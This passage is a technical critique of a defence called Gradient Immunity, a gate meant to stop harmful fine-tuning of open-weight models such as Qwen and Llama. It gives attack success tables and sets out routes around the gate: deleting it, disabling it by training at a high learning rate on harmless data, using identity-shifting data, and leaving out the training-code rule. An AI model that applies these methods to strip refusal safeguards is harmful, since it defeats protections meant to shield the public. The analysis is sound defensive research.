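In practice, this rule, or gate, does all the blocking, because it replaces the true gradient with zero. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that attackers could circumvent defences that hid useful gradients to protect against adversarial examples.

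### Choosing the threshold

An exact null space exists only for a small number of harmful examples. On Qwen, the limits were 91 examples from JailbreakBench, 45 from BeaverTails and 14 from HarmBench. On Llama, they were 73, 35 and 13. The main experiments built W from 100 examples, so they needed an approximate null space, which uses the directions with the smallest singular values.

The provider then measures r(h) on a reference set of harmful examples and chooses what share of them to block. The main experiments used the strictest policy, which sets τ to the largest ratio in the set and so blocks every reference example. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.00044 to 0.0046. The component that distinguishes harmful from harmless examples can therefore be less than half a percent of the hidden state's length. The team warns that even minor changes in data format can make the null space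 ineffective.

### Results in six settings

The team trained both models on harmful examples from each of the three datasets and compared the gate with three methods that prepare a model before release. According to *A Few Steps Further*, Booster simulates a harmful training step and penalises the resulting drop in the loss on harmful replies. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful replies towards random noise, and Antibody trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. Antibody's full method also reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning, which requires a provider to control that process.

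The table gives attack success rates, along with the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate let through.

| Model and dataset | Before training | After, no defence | After, Booster | After, Antibody | After, gate | Harmless examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 16% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 9% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 30% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
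| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 62% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 10% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 43.5% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

RepNoise is missing from the table because it badly damaged the model's text in three of the six settings.

With the gate, attack success was exactly the same after training as before. The set-up guarantees this result, and a gate that only matched inputs against a list of the attacker's examples would have done equally well. On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the same 100 examples were used to build the layer and to attack the model. On BeaverTails, the reference set used to fix the threshold also covered the attacker's data. The gate therefore blocked every training example from the first step. The attack trained only the last five Transformer layers, which all lie below the gate, so their gradients were zero and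 the model could not learn from the data.

The pass rates are more informative because they show whether the gate can separate harmful examples from harmless ones. It separated them perfectly on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, but on BeaverTails it blocked 21% of harmless examples with Qwen and 31% with Llama. A customer with similar data would lose all gradient from the blocked examples. The team explains that BeaverTails' own harmless examples are harder to tell apart from harmful ones than Alpaca's, and that the two groups overlap more as the harmful set grows.

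A looser threshold blocks fewer harmless examples. On Qwen, a threshold set to block 95% of harmful examples let through all harmless BeaverTails examples when the team built W from about 200 harmful ones, and over 60% when they used 500. But that threshold would also let through about five examples from a 100-example attack, and Lee and colleagues found that five could be enough to remove refusal from Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful examples that get through may be less typical and do less damage, but nobody has tested this.

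### Examples outside the protected region

The team did not run the most important test, an attack using harmful examples with ratios above the threshold, outside the protected region. The main text describes a small fraction of harmful examples escaping the gate, but the experiment it refers to trained on harmless data that differed from the reference set. That experiment measured whether the gate still separated the two groups, not whether the model became more harmful.

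That experiment still exposed a weakness. The team froze the threshold for Qwen on BeaverTails, then trained at three learning rates.

| Learning rate, relative to the main experiments | Harmless examples passed | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79% | 100% |
| One quarter | 78% | 100% |
| The same | 59% | 100% |
| 7.5 times as high | 100% | 0% |

At the highest rate, harmless training shifted the hidden states so far that the gate no longer blocked any harmful examples. An attacker could therefore try to disable the gate with harmless data before any harmful training, without touching the protected module. The team doesn't report whether the model remained useful after such large updates, so the attack may not be practical.

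Ordinary training on Alpaca also moved the boundary. The threshold needed to block 95% of harmful examples changed noticeably at first and then settled. The team suggests running this kind of training before release and setting the threshold afterwards. This can account for the provider's own training, but not for whatever the recipient does later.

An attacker could also look for data that pass the gate from the start. Under the threat model, they can choose any data and see whether an example produces a gradient in the layers below. Identity-shifting data are a plausible candidate because they contain no openly harmful content, so they may fall on the harmless side of the threshold.

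An example that passes the gate is more dangerous here than it would be under GuardSpace. GuardSpace removes the protected part of every example's influence, so a benign-looking example in the earlier illustration kept 69% of its effect on a harmful prompt. The gate either blocks an example completely or lets its whole gradient through, and it doesn't limit what the resulting update can change. A few examples that pass could therefore weaken refusal even on the prompts used to build W. The team acknowledges that harmful updates that escape blocking can gradually deform the hidden states the gate depends on.

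### How the threat model gives control back to the provider

Gradient Immunity divides the released weights into an open part, which the attacker trains, and a protected part, which stays fixed. The attacker chooses the data, optimiser and training pipeline, but the threat model excludes any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or independently retrains the protected part. It also limits the attacker to a small budget, such as one GPU with 80 GB of memory and about 100 harmful examples.

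The exclusion restores much of the control that the provider gives up by releasing the weights. The protected module works like a projection in a closed service, except that the training program runs on the attacker's computer. The assumption must also cover the training software, not just the module's parameters, because ordinary backpropagation will pass the harmful gradient through unless the software applies the gate's artificial rule for gradients. An attacker who really controlled the pipeline could leave that rule out.

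The team justifies the exclusion by arguing that attacks on the component require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That seems wrong for the version they tested. Because the Inverse Adapter restores the hidden state almost exactly, an attacker who deletes both components gets back the original model without retraining or loss of quality. For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker could also download the original.

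The training budget is a less serious restriction, since the attack on the undefended models needed only 100 examples. But it means we don't know how well the gate would work against a larger and more varied dataset. *A Few Steps Further* used 9,000 harmful examples, and a reference set of one or two hundred would have much more difficulty covering them.

### What could keep the component in place

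*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can easily disable safety tools that sit outside the model. The gate is close to such a tool because it depends on a rule in the training code. The paper also argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a realistic aim is to make harmful training require substantial resources. By that standard, a module that someone can delete with little effort adds almost no protection.

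*Gradient Immunity* lists freezing, encryption and fusion with neighbouring computation as ways to protect the component. Freezing is only a setting in the training program. Encryption helps only if the recipient's computer can use the component without revealing it. The paper explores fusion in most detail, and proposes training a single block to imitate both the Inverse Adapter and the Transformer layer that follows it, so that the two are harder to separate. In the main experiments no Transformer layer follows the adapter, so the provider would have to move it to use this method. The paper calls the idea a preliminary feasibility check and doesn't test whether an attacker could undo the fusion.

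*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) explains why fusion is difficult. A module that blocks gradients must be inseparable from the model, and it must be learned through training, because an informed attacker can remove or reverse a hand-made one. But a block trained to imitate another is usually smooth, so it is hard to reproduce the extreme gradients that would obstruct an attacker's training. Hiding such a barrier well also makes it harder to preserve the model's quality.

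Their own method replaces parts of the network with much deeper equivalents that take far more memory to train. None of the adaptive attacks they tried brought the memory requirement back to a low level. However, every customer who fine-tunes the model also needs the extra memory, because the method doesn't distinguish harmful training from useful training.

There are also theoretical limits on how much the weights alone can slow an attacker. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rescale a layer so that training becomes unstable, then add a second layer that restores the output. The two layers cancel out, like the cubic layer and its inverse, and Rosati and colleagues note that an attacker could merge them. They also prove that an attacker can undo a broad class of such methods by adding layers, with overhead that grows linearly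 with model size. The proof doesn't directly cover a gate that replaces the gradient, but an attacker can simply delete that gate.

A secret key might avoid the need for a removable component. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) trains models whose restricted capabilities are available only with a key. These models, at 180 million and 650 million parameters, are much smaller than the ones in the projection experiments, and the developer has to build in the restriction during pretraining.

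Hardware could enforce the component's use more directly. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that the computer's owner can't inspect or alter, even with full control of the operating system. Putting only the cubic layer and its inverse inside wouldn't help, because the same hidden state would go in and come out, so the owner could skip them. The environment would have to hold something the model can't work without, such as the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and it would have to take part in training as well as inference.

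Protecting a larger part of the model is hard because this hardware has little memory and computes slowly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examine systems that keep only light operations on the protected hardware and send disguised weights to an ordinary graphics processor. Their attack built accurate copies of models protected by several published schemes. They propose a stronger disguise but tested it only against the same attack, not one adapted to the new design. These systems were meant to prevent theft of the weights, and nobody has yet shown that they can be used to police training.
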